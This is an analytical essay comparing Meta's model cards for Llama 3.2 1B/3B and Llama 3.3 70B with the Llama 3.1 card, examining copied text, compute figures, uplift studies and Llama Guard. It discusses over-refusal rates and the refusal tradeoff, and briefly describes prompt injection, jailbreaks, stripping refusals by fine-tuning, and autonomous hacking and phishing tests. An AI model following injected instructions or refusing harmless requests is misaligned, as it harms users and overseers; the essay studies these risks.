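# Meta's Model Cards for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Llama 3.3 70B

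## The two cards and what changed from the Llama 3.1 card

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, which people can download and run on their own machines. Meta publishes a model card with each release, describing the model, how it was trained and tested, and its limits. In September 2024 Meta published a card for two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and in December 2024 another for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Both reuse most of the text of the July 2024 card for Llama 3.1, so a sentence about testing in either card may refer to tests of that card's own model or of an older one.

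*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages with nine parts: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people and the conditions that might change how well the model works), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its main emphasis was on breaking down test results by group. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems already in use made more errors on darker-skinned women.

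Meta's cards are far longer than two pages and follow only part of this plan. They don't report results by sex, age or race. The Llama 3.1 and 3.2 cards come closest, with a table that splits scores on one general-knowledge benchmark, MMLU, by language. The Llama 3.3 card has no such table.

### The models and how Meta made them

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 in three sizes, 8B, 70B and 405B, where B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each size comes as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as an instruct model, trained further to follow requests and to refuse some of them.

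The lightweight models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, followed on 25 September 2024. They handle only text and are small enough to run on a phone. On the same day Meta released two multimodal models, 11B and 90B, which take images as well as text.

Meta made the lightweight models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B rather than training them from scratch. According to the release announcement, Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), its engineers removed parts of the network in a single pass and adjusted what remained. Pruning reduces a model's ability somewhat, and Meta used distillation to recover what was lost. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, called a logit. Meta computed these scores with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and used them as training targets for the small models. A small model trained this way learns from the larger models' scores for all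 the possible tokens, whereas ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. To make the instruct versions, Meta then ran several rounds of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), rejection sampling (the model writes several answers and Meta keeps the best) and direct preference optimization (training on pairs of a better and a worse answer).

In the Llama 3.2 card Meta names both teacher models but leaves out which model it pruned. For that a reader needs the announcement.

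Meta released Llama 3.3 70B on 6 December 2024, only as an instruct model. Its lineage is harder to establish because Meta doesn't name an older model as the starting point in the text of the card. The card describes the training data as "a new mix of publicly available online data", a phrase that was already in the Llama 3.1 card. But an entry at the foot of the card's page on Hugging Face, the website where Meta distributes the models, lists Llama 3.1 70B as the base model. If that entry is right, Llama 3.3 has the same base as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and the two differ because of the later training that turns a base model into an instruct model.

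### The three cards side by side

All three cards begin with a description of the model, followed by its intended uses, sample code, hardware and energy use, training data and benchmark scores. The longest prose section, "Responsibility & Safety", covers safety training, red teaming (experts trying to make the model produce harmful output) and the system safeguards that developers should place around the model, such as Llama Guard, a separate tool that filters prompts and answers. It also singles out three critical risks: CBRNE weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety and cyberattacks. Each card ends with a passage on values and limitations. On Hugging Face, two legal texts appear above the card: the Community License, Meta's contract for using the model, and the Acceptable Use Policy, the list of forbidden uses that the contract incorporates.

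In the table, "kept" means the text matches the Llama 3.1 card word for word, apart from version numbers, paragraph labels and corrections of a word or two. An uplift test compares people working with a model to people working without it.

| Part | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (September 2024) | Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Chat; using outputs to train other models | Reworded: phone and agent uses added, training of other models dropped | Kept |
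| Compute and emissions | Three models and their total | New figures; column for computing logits added | Prose total kept; table cut to one row |
| Training data | About 15 trillion tokens; fine-tuning data in one sentence | Reworded: up to 9 trillion tokens, distillation added, fine-tuning sentence dropped | Kept |
| Benchmarks | Base, instruct and by-language tables | New scores, same kinds of table | New scores; base and by-language tables dropped |
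| Safety training | Data, refusals and tone | Kept, with one sentence reworded | Kept |
| System safeguards | Developers expected to add them | Kept | Kept |
| Capabilities needing care | Tool use; languages | Dropped in favor of a link to the 3.1 card; advice on phones and similar devices added | Kept, without the opening lines |
| Safety evaluations | Common uses and specific capabilities | Shortened; specific capabilities dropped | Kept |
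| Red teaming | Recurring exercises with experts | Kept | Kept |
| CBRNE weapons | Uplift test | Reworded: older test applied to the new models | Reworded: "Llama 3 family" |
| Child safety | Expert red teaming | Kept | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Hacking, ransomware and spear-phishing studies | Reworded; spear-phishing study dropped | Reworded; spear-phishing study dropped |
| Values and limitations | General statement | Kept | Kept |
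| Acceptable Use Policy | List of forbidden uses | Items added, and a clause on the European Union | Same as Llama 3.2 |

The Llama 3.3 card, from December, is nearly a copy of the Llama 3.1 card from July. Both put developers "in the driver seat", an error Meta had corrected to "driver's seat" in the September card for Llama 3.2. Whoever prepared the December card seems to have worked from the July file, although the use policy above the card includes the September additions. The December card also keeps a line about what pretrained (base) models are good for, though the Llama 3.3 release has no base model.

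A sentence marked "kept" was true of Llama 3.1 when Meta wrote it, but its reappearance five months later is weak evidence that anyone repeated the work. The copied statements could still be true, since Meta may well have used the same safety data and red team for all three releases.

### Two checks with GPU hours

Copied text is easier to spot in numbers than in prose, because numbers have to add up. The best place to look is the passage on training compute, which Meta measures in GPU hours (one graphics processor running for one hour).

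In the prose of the Llama 3.3 card, Meta puts training at 39.3 million GPU hours and 11,390 tons of CO2 equivalent. The table just below has 7.0 million hours and 2,040 tons. Nothing in the card explains the difference, but the Llama 3.1 card does:

| Model | GPU hours | Tons of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 2,040 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 8,930 |
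| Total | 39.3 million | 11,390 |

The training figures in the text of the December card are totals for the entire Llama 3.1 family, carried over unchanged from the July card. Quoting them for Llama 3.3 overstates its training resource use more than fivefold.

The table row in the December card is not new either, since its hours and emissions both match the Llama 3.1 70B row. The matching emissions are not separate evidence, because in all three cards emissions are nearly proportional to hours, at about 0.29 tons per thousand hours. The row is consistent with the Hugging Face entry if Meta built Llama 3.3 on the Llama 3.1 70B base and the 7.0 million hours were spent training that base. But then the card gives no separate figure for the training that made Llama 3.3 a different model. That training may have been too short to change a number rounded to the nearest hundred thousand hours, or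 Meta may not have updated the row, and the card doesn't show which.

The Llama 3.2 card has a smaller mismatch. The total in its prose is 916,000 GPU hours, made up of 370,000 for the 1B model, 460,000 for the 3B model and 86,000 for computing the teachers' logits. The current table has four more rows, for compressed versions of the two models. Its training column adds up to 833,000 hours, or about 919,000 with the logits. The 3,000-hour difference is small, but it shows that Meta changed the table after writing the prose.

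Meta includes the 86,000 hours of logit computation in its total for hours but not in its total for emissions. The emissions total is 240 tons, made up of 107 tons for the 1B and 133 for the 3B. At 0.29 tons per thousand hours, the logit computation would add about 25 tons.

### The October revision of the Llama 3.2 card

The four extra rows belong to quantized models. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. Meta released quantized versions of the 1B and 3B instruct models on 24 October 2024 and announced them in *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024). On the same day, the Hugging Face user pcuenq submitted a new version of the card in *Upload README.md with huggingface_hub*, with the note "Update model card". The new version added 108 lines and removed 55, and a colleague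 merged it that day.

Early copies confirm the order of events. A copy of Meta's card from 27 September 2024 lists no quantized models, and its table adds up to exactly 916,000 hours. Mozilla's *LLaMA 3.2 1B Instruct* (2024), a repackaged version of the 1B model, has the same early text.

The current Llama 3.2 card has the same safety section, word for word, as the September copy. Meta added a description of the quantization methods, speed measurements on a phone and benchmark columns for the new versions. It also changed two older scores without giving a reason in the card. The 3B model's score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 47.3 to 48.0. Llama 3.1 8B's score on BFCL V2, a test of tool use, fell from 70.9 to 67.1, almost level with the 3B model's 67.0. Anyone who cites the Llama 3.2 card should therefore note which version they read.

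The unchanged safety section is the more serious matter, because two of the four quantized models had further training. For these two, which it calls QLoRA, Meta ran another full round of supervised fine-tuning while simulating low precision, then a round on small added layers, then direct preference optimization. It used the same data as for the originals, which is somewhat reassuring, but each step could still change what a model refuses. Meta's announcement says that the quantized models "apply the same quality and safety requirements" as the originals. The card has scores for the quantized models on knowledge, mathematics and tool use, but no safety scores for them or the originals, so a reader cannot compare their safety.

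### Training data and the outside ratings

Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data in full. They asked at minimum for the distribution of the data over relevant factors, which for a language model might mean the share of each language or type of source. Meta's cards fall short of this, since none gives the proportion of any language or names a dataset behind the original models. For Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Meta discloses about 15 trillion tokens from "publicly available sources", a cutoff of December 2023, and fine-tuning on public instruction datasets plus more than 25 million synthetic examples. For the lightweight models, it discloses up to 9 trillion tokens, the same cutoff and the two teachers. According to all three cards, the safety data combines human-written material from vendors with synthetic material. The only dataset Meta names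 as having been used to make a model is WikiText 2, in the current Llama 3.2 card. Meta used fewer than a thousand samples from it to quantize the versions it calls SpinQuant.

The European Open Source AI Index, a project with support from the Dutch Research Council, rates how open AI models are. In its entry for this model, *Llama 3.3*, last updated in March 2026, the reviewers found the base model's data "nowhere disclosed or documented". They also found no datasheet (a separate document describing the data), no training code and no account of the training process in the card. They write that Meta offers only an assurance of quality about the fine-tuning data. That is slightly harsh, because the card also mentions public datasets and synthetic examples, though without enough detail to identify the data. The reviewers looked for a Llama 3.3 base model on Hugging Face and found no page for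 one, as would be expected if Meta reused the Llama 3.1 base.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, while the average fell from 58 to 40, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Stanford revised its indicators between the two editions, which may explain some of the drop. Meta lost points in the same areas as other companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were most opaque about training data and training compute.

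The 2025 score is for Llama 4, a later model, so it applies only partly to the 2024 cards. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which contains the detailed scoring, gives Meta 5 of the 20 points for data. Meta got no points for its largest public datasets, sources of synthetic data, filtering methods or mix of languages, and the 2024 cards omit much the same information. Meta also lost the points for compute and energy because it reported GPU hours and watts, while Stanford CRFM wanted a count of arithmetic operations and an energy figure in units such as megawatt-hours. The Llama 3.2 and 3.3 cards also use GPU hours and watts. Meta scored zero on the stages of training for Llama 4, but the older Llama 3.2 card describes pruning, distillation and the three steps of instruct training.

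Meta does better in a different kind of survey. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, counted safety-related keywords in the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Meta's and Google's models had more of these keywords than most. But a keyword count doesn't distinguish a test from a mention of a test, and a copied safety section scores as high as a new one. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that safety sections seldom specify how anyone ran the evaluations or what failures they saw, and that developers rarely disclose which older models shaped a new one. Meta does disclose this for the lightweight models, but for Llama 3.3 the only indication is the base-model entry at the bottom of a web page.

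## Checking the critical-risk statements against the tests behind them

In each passage on the three critical risks, Meta describes a test but does not report the result. A reader who wants evidence that these models were safe to release will look at these passages first.

| Risk | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRNE weapons | Uplift test of "Llama 3.1 models" | Uplift test of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, which Meta has "determined" also applies to 1B and 3B | Uplift test of "the Llama 3 family of models" |
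| Child safety | Expert red teaming for "Llama 3" | Same text | Same text |
| Cyberattacks | Uplift, autonomous-attack and phishing studies | Uplift and autonomous-attack studies of 405B, which Meta "broadly" believes also apply | Uplift study of "the Llama 3 family of LLMs"; autonomous-attack study |

Meta at least states its argument in the Llama 3.2 card. It calls the 1B and 3B models "smaller and less capable derivatives of Llama 3.1" and infers that tests of the larger models cover them. It is more confident about weapons ("determined") than about cyberattacks ("broadly believe"), but doesn't explain why.

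Meta makes no such argument in the Llama 3.3 card. It published its tests in July 2024, more than four months before it released Llama 3.3, and "Llama 3" in those publications mostly means the July models. The card's phrase "the Llama 3 family" still sounds as if it includes Llama 3.3. Meta may have repeated the tests for that model, but nothing in the card confirms it. The July card has "Llama 3.1 models" where this one has "the Llama 3 family", so someone edited the sentence and made it vaguer.

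The child-safety text is the hardest to check. According to all three cards, experts probed the models for harmful output, and Meta used what they learned to extend its benchmarks and guide fine-tuning. Meta doesn't say how many experts took part, how often the models failed or whether it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Its technical report on the July models has almost the same paragraph, also without a result. Meta has good reason to keep the prompts private, but it could publish a failure rate without revealing anything dangerous. The text also mentions "new in-depth sessions" for Llama 3, which Meta still called new in December although they dated from July.

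Both later cards drop the July card's paragraph on phishing. That paragraph ended with the cyberattack passage's only reference to a source, a white paper on Llama 3.1 and cybersecurity. Readers of the later cards can see that Meta ran cyber studies, but not where to find them.

### The chemical and biological study

In this study, described in the technical report, Meta put participants in teams of two. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each team had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model with web search, a library of several hundred relevant scientific papers and tools for running code.

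Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. To reduce bias, they used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgments over several rounds. Meta pooled the scores and found "no significant uplift". The finding also held for the 70B and 405B models separately, and for chemical and biological scenarios separately. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

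The design's main strengths are the control group and the tools that Meta gave the model. But Meta didn't publish the scores or the number of teams. "No significant uplift" means only that chance could explain the difference between the groups, and with few teams, chance can explain quite a large difference. Meta states that its sample was sufficient based on a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. It doesn't give that size, so readers can't tell how much uplift the study could have missed.

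The wording in the cards is also broader than the study. The heading covers radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but the scenarios were only chemical or biological. Meta also writes in the cards of attackers' ability to "plan or carry out attacks", but the teams only wrote plans. Experts judged whether anyone could have carried them out.

Outside researchers disagree about how much danger such studies miss. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, a 2025 paper for the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that existing assessments understate the danger. They found that Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They also reject the assumption that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice and hard to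 put into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had concluded nearly the opposite six months earlier. It found that, on the evidence then available, public language models did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack beyond what internet access already allowed. Even with the right information, an attacker must still make the agent and release it.

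These positions conflict less than they seem to. Brent and McKelvey judged whether a model's guidance was accurate. Meta measured whether teams with a model wrote better plans than teams with a search engine. If accurate guidance is already online, a model can provide it without improving on the plans teams write with a search engine. Meta's result, based on six hours of planning, is decent evidence about planning but weak evidence about the rest of the task, including the laboratory work in Brent and McKelvey's example.

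### The cyber studies

The cyberattack statements are easier to trace. Meta's own paper, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), includes the test designs, many of the numbers and a frank list of weaknesses. It is presumably the white paper that the July card mentions.

The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees for the uplift study, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 without. Each participant spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour on a different machine using both a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed: scanning the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining full control.

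The novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, an increase of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). If the model made no difference, a gap as large as the novices' would turn up about a third of the time. No novice gained full control of a machine, with or without the model.

This result doesn't show that the model is useless to a novice. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was smaller than they wanted and that they could detect only large effects. An increase of 22% would matter if it were real, but the study can't establish it or rule it out. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice from the first hour may have raised the later scores, while fatigue or time pressure may have lowered them. Both machines were also among the easiest on the training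 site. The study makes a dramatic benefit unlikely, at least on easy targets, but supports few other conclusions.

In the autonomous-attack study, each model worked alone from one computer to attack a Windows server, issuing commands and reading the output for 100 rounds. The researchers gave it five leaked usernames and passwords, one of which was genuine. The models were good at finding open ports and services, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed.

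Meta's two accounts give different numbers of runs. The technical report has 20 runs with Llama 3.1 70B and 23 with 405B. In the main text of *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan and colleagues refer to 85 runs of "the model", which reads as though all 85 were Llama. Their appendix has the breakdown:

| Model | Runs |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22 |
| Qwen2 72B | 20 |
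| Total | 85 |

So the two papers agree, and the evidence about Llama comes from 43 runs. Anyone who cites 85 roughly doubles it.

The phishing study is the one Meta left out of the later cards. In the July card, Meta calls it a study of "social engineering uplift", but it didn't test uplift because it didn't compare people with and without a model. Instead, a Llama model tried to talk a second language model, which played the victim, into something like installing malware, and a third model judged the attempts. The judge rated 24% of Llama 3 70B's attempts successful, compared with 14% of 405B's.

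The 70B attacker may have had an advantage, because the victim and the judge were also Llama 3 70B. Four human graders checked a small sample, and their persuasiveness scores correlated closely with the judge's (0.89 across the models). They gave 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 2.90. The result is too weak to show that 70B is the better phisher, but it fits poorly with the idea that a smaller model is always safer. Meta gives no reason for dropping the study.

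### Which versions Meta tested

About a week after the July release, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, objected that Meta appeared, from the technical report, to have tested only the version of Llama 3.1 with safety training. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further to remove its refusals, and researchers had done this to Llama 2 for about $200. The group saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether a model with its refusals removed could help with biological weapons.

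*CYBERSECEVAL 3* partly addresses this for the cyber studies. Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama for the phishing test so that safety training wouldn't hide what the models could do. For the uplift and autonomous-attack studies, they used an "unmoderated" 405B model. They don't define "unmoderated", which could mean a model without safety training or the ordinary instruct model without a filter such as Llama Guard.

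None of this answers the objection's main concern, which was biology. In its account of the chemical and biological study, Meta doesn't specify which version of the model the teams used. If they used the ordinary instruct model, it may have refused some of their requests, and "no significant uplift" would then partly reflect refusals that an attacker could remove.

### Do the results carry over to Llama 3.2 1B and 3B?

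Meta's argument for the lightweight models is that the larger models gave attackers no significant help, and weaker models should give even less. The Llama 3.2 card compares the new models only with Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta did not use in either uplift study. The July card has the scores for the models it did use, on the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 3.2 1B | 3.2 3B | 3.1 8B | 3.1 70B | 3.1 405B |
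|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 49.3 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.4 | 77.7 | 84.5 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 30.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 |
| Nexus (tool use) | 13.5 | 34.3 | 38.5 | 56.7 | 58.7 |

The 1B and 3B models are plainly "less capable" than the 405B model. The 3B model ties the 8B model on a set of hard science questions and beats it on a summarization test (19.0 to 17.2), but the gap to 405B is wide. The 1B model won't turn a novice into a hacker if 405B couldn't.

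The argument works where doing harm takes skill. It is much weaker for child safety, because writing abusive text takes no special ability and the main protection is the model's refusals. Meta doesn't make the argument for child safety and only repeats the July text.

It also assumes that a small model stays as weak as it was at release. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models on CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Three of the models were tested both with and without writing out a chain of reasoning before acting. Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B solved none of the challenges without reasoning and 5% with it. Qwen-3-32B went from 5% to 17.5%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 20% to 22.5%. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba made by training a Qwen 2.5 model further for reasoning, solved 10%, while Qwen-2.5-32B solved 2.5%.

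Better tools can have a similar effect. Wan and colleagues cite work at Google in which an agent framework, software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, raised scores on an earlier version of their benchmark by up to 20 times. They used a simpler setup in their own autonomous tests.

These gains are small, since 5% of CyBench is two challenges and each model had a single run. The Qwen models are also considerably stronger than the lightweight Llamas. Llama 3.1 8B, the parent of both lightweight Llamas, scores higher than either on most benchmarks but solved no CyBench challenges. It seems unlikely that extra training would make a 1B or 3B model highly capable at hacking, but that is a judgment about how far small models can improve, which Meta's tests of 405B didn't measure.

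### Do they carry over to Llama 3.3?

The argument that a model is too weak to pose a critical risk can't be used for Llama 3.3. Meta's card shows it beating Llama 3.1 405B on three of the nine benchmarks and close behind on several others. Shanghai AI Lab tested the same models independently, so its results can be used to check Meta's. Meta and the lab used different settings, so scores are comparable only within a row.

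| Benchmark | Tester | 3.1 70B | 3.3 70B | 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | Meta | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| | Shanghai AI Lab | 80.2 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| MATH | Meta | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| | Shanghai AI Lab | 67.0 | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | Meta | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| | Shanghai AI Lab | 45.0 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| MMLU Pro (harder general knowledge) | Meta | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
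| | Shanghai AI Lab | 68.0 | 71.2 | 73.8 |

Llama 3.3 does lead 405B in following instructions and mathematics, but not in science, and 405B still has broader knowledge. Because the two models are about equally capable overall, Meta would need a different argument for Llama 3.3, that it probably adds little risk because 405B showed no significant uplift. That argument is reasonable, but it leaves less margin for error than the one for the 1B and 3B models. If the July studies missed a moderate effect of 405B, Llama 3.3 could have the same effect or a slightly larger one.

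General benchmarks are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities, and here the outside tests are more useful:

| Shanghai AI Lab's tests | 3.1 70B | 3.3 70B | 3.1 405B | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench (hacking challenges) | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | – |
| PACEBench (realistic attacks) | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| BioLP-Bench (finding errors in lab protocols) | 3.6 | 5.4 | 12.0 | 38.4 |
| ProtocolQA (fixing lab protocols) | 40.7 | 38.9 | 45.4 | 79.0 |
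| WMDP-Biology (hazardous knowledge) | 83.2 | 81.6 | 85.1 | 60.5 |

Llama 3.3 solved three hacking challenges and 405B solved one, a difference that could easily be luck. On PACEBench, where a model has to break into realistic systems, no Llama model scored above zero. Shanghai AI Lab proposed treating a 40% success rate on CyBench as an early warning, and Llama 3.3 is far below that.

In biology, Llama 3.3 trails 405B on all three tests. Like every model in the study, it scores higher than human experts on WMDP-Biology, which tests hazardous knowledge, but it does far worse than they do at finding errors in laboratory procedures. These question-and-answer tests don't measure uplift, and Shanghai AI Lab presents them as a substitute for studies with people. For most of the models it tested, the lab could not rule out a level of biological and chemical risk that calls for stronger safeguards.

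So the best public evidence that the July results extend to Llama 3.3 comes from a Chinese laboratory, seven months after the release. It is moderately reassuring about what the model can do, but it doesn't cover how many people can use it. More people may be able to use Llama 3.3 than 405B, because it offers similar ability at about a sixth of the size and so runs on much cheaper hardware.

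## What the cards ask developers to add and test

The uplift studies concern attackers. A company that builds an ordinary application on one of these models has the more everyday problem of how often the model will answer a user's harmful request or refuse a harmless one. In both cards, Meta leaves much of the work on that problem to the company.

Meta trains the instruct models to handle "a standard set of harms". It asks developers to write a policy for their own application, put system safeguards around the model and test the whole system. Under the Community License, the developer alone is responsible for deciding whether the model suits a given use, and Meta gives no warranty. Meta advises using safeguards such as Llama Guard, but the license doesn't require any.

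### Six steps for a developer

Meta spreads its instructions over several passages of each card. The table puts them in the order in which a developer would need them.

| Step | Llama 3.2 card | Llama 3.3 card |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the use and the languages are within scope | "Supported Languages", "Out of Scope" | "Out-of-scope", "Multilinguality" |
| 2. Write a policy on what the application may answer | "Responsible Deployment" | "Responsible deployment" |
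| 3. Add system safeguards | "Safety as a System", "Constrained Environments" | "Llama 3.3 systems" |
| 4. Set rules for tools and vet outside services | Link to the Llama 3.1 card | "Tool-use" |
| 5. Build a test set for the application | "Scaled Evaluations" | "Evaluations" |
| 6. Test and tune the whole application before launch | "Testing" | Last paragraph of the card |

The supported languages are English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. In the December card, Meta "strongly" discourages conversation in any other language unless the developer adds fine-tuning and system controls. Meta had found with the July models that safety training in English doesn't readily carry over to other languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, the parent of the lightweight models, gave safe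 responses to 83% of harmful prompts in English, 32% in Arabic and 15% in Korean. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 87% in English and 81% in both Arabic and Korean, so a model of similar size can respond safely to most of these prompts. Users can type in unsupported languages, so even an English-only application needs a way to handle them.

Meta recommends safeguards "as required" for most applications but expects them for agents, which use tools to act on a user's behalf. One reason is prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions that the model then follows. Such attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 405B 21.7% of the time in Meta's tests. According to Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), Prompt Guard sorts inputs into harmless text, injections and jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's safety training). It caught 99.5% of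 injections that resembled its training data but only 71.4% of a less familiar set hidden in outside material. A developer who relies on it should still limit what an agent's tools can do.

Safeguards can also increase refusals of harmless prompts. When Meta used the 8B version of Llama Guard to filter both prompts and replies for Llama 3.1 405B in English, harmful answers fell by 86%, but these false refusals roughly doubled. Filtering only the replies cut harmful answers by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%. For many applications, filtering only the replies looks like the better choice.

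The evaluation passages in Meta's cards describe tests of Llama models together with such filters, so a developer who runs the model alone is using a different system from the one described.

*MinorBench* (2025) is a useful example for step 5. It tested six models, including Llama 3.3 70B, on 299 prompts about topics unsuitable for children. It gave each model every prompt under four system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and counted refusals. A developer could do the same with its own policy and system prompts.

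The test set needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones (r = −0.03), so a model that often refuses is not necessarily safe.

### Why small models get their own passage

Only the Llama 3.2 card covers "constrained environments", meaning phones and similar devices. Meta warns that systems using small models have "a different alignment profile and safety/helpfulness tradeoff" from larger systems, but doesn't say in which direction the tradeoff differs. It recommends a lighter safeguard, Llama Guard 3-1B or its mobile version, and tells developers to make sure the system is safe enough for their use.

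Meta's technical report on the July models uses two measures: the violation rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model answers, and the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses. Training a model to refuse more tends to lower the first and raise the second. Meta tried different mixtures of safety and helpfulness examples and found that an 8B model needed a larger proportion of safety examples than a 70B model to become comparably safe. Keeping both rates low was also harder in the smaller model. Larger models were better at telling a harmful request from one that only sounds harmful, such as how to steal the spotlight from a friend.

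Meta compared 8B with 70B, so applying the finding to 1B and 3B is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. If it holds, the lightweight models answer more harmful requests than Llama 3.1 8B, refuse more harmless ones, or both. Developers can't check this in the new cards, because neither gives a violation rate or a false refusal rate. Meta's *Connect 2024* (2024), published with the Llama 3.2 release, mentions risk assessments, red teaming and safety evaluations of the fine-tuned models but gives no results.

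The rates Meta published in July 2024 are mostly in charts for the 405B model. They come from internal benchmarks with more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. Meta acknowledged that outsiders couldn't reproduce the numbers, so it didn't name the competing models in its charts.

### How Llama Guard 3-1B works

Llama Guard 3-1B is a language model that Meta fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 1B to classify text. A developer gives it a user's prompt or an assistant's reply, and it generates "safe" or "unsafe". It adds codes for the types of harm after "unsafe". The 13 types, which include violent crimes, privacy and self-harm, follow a list from the industry consortium MLCommons.

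To make the mobile version, Meta pruned the guard to 1,123 million parameters and trained it to match the outputs of the 8B guard. A Llama model normally scores about 128,000 possible output tokens, but the guard needs only 20, so Meta then removed the output layer's connections for the rest. Finally, it stored the weights at 4 bits each. The result takes up about 440 MB, a seventh the size of the ordinary version, and generates at least 30 tokens a second on an Android phone.

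Meta measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. A perfect score is 1. The percentage after each score is the share of harmless items the filter flags.

| Guard | English | Hindi | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.939 / 4.0% | 0.871 / 5.0% | 0.884 / 4.4% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.899 / 9.0% | 0.680 / 5.7% | 0.821 / 6.8% |
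| Mobile version | 0.904 / 8.4% | 0.564 / 11.4% | 0.737 / 15.2% |

In Meta's internal English tests, the mobile version does slightly better than the larger model it came from, probably because it was trained using the 8B guard. But on XSTest, a public set that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, it flags more than twice as many harmless prompts as the ordinary 1B guard. It also scores poorly in Hindi, one of the eight supported languages. Meta advises developers to consider the 8B guard where they can run it.

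### A phone assistant with a guard

Suppose a developer builds an English-language phone assistant on the SpinQuant version of Llama 3.2 1B and adds the mobile guard. Meta measured the model's memory use at 1,921 MB on a OnePlus 12 phone. Adding 440 MB for the guard brings the total to 2,361 MB.

That total is probably too low. Without the trimmed output layer, the guard has about 860 million parameters, which take up 430 MB at half a byte each. The 440 MB is therefore roughly the size of the stored weights, and a running model needs more memory than that. The assistant uses 838 MB more than the size of its 1,083 MB file. If the guard also needed an extra 838 MB, the total would be about 3,200 MB. The ordinary 1B guard would be a bad fit here because, at about 3 GB, it is larger than the assistant it protects.

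The number of harmful items the guard misses takes a little algebra, because an F1 score doesn't give it directly. For the 8B guard, Meta also published the share of harmful items caught (93.1%) and the share of alarms that were correct (94.7%). Together with the 4.0% false positive rate, these imply about 1.3 harmless items for every harmful one in the English test. The 8B guard's scores are the same in both of Meta's publications, so the small guards probably took the same test. With *f* as the false positive rate, the share of harmful items caught is then

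F1 × (1 + 1.3*f*) / (2 − F1)

For the mobile guard this is 0.904 × 1.109 / 1.096, or about 91.5%.

| Guard | Missed per 10,000 harmful items | Blocked per 10,000 harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 690 | 400 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | about 880 | 900 |
| Mobile version | about 850 | 840 |

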